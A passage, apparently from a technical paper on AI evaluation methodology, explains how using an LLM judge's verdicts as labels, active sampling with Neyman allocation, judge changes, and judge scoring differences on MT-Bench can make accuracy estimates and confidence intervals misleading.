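If the evaluator uses a judge's verdicts as the labels, every guarantee in the earlier sections applies to the share of outputs that this judge passes with this prompt. Active selection can then make the result more misleading. In the 80/20 example, 100 uniformly sampled verdicts give an interval that contains the true accuracy about 82% of the time, mainly because it is wide. The judge passes every easy output, so Neyman allocation puts nearly all the verdicts in the hard group. This reduces the standard error from 2.7 points to 1.0, and the interval then contains the true accuracy only about 19% of the time.

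The two-rater method avoids this only if the expensive rater is the standard the evaluator cares about. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, that rater was Gemini, so the estimate describes Gemini's preferences, which could differ from those of the site's users.

A new judge can also change a system's score even if the system stays the same, so evaluators who use Factorized Active Querying on judged tasks should check that the earlier models' results came from the same judge and prompt. Otherwise the predictions will be less accurate, although the estimate will still be unbiased for the new judge's verdicts.

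Comparing two systems removes a judge's bias only if the bias affects both equally. On MT-Bench, Qwen as judge gave its own answers and Gemini 3 Flash's the same average score, 8.02, while Claude as judge scored Gemini's answers 2.7 points higher on average. An evaluator therefore needs human grades for outputs from both systems, because a correction measured on one may be wrong for the other.
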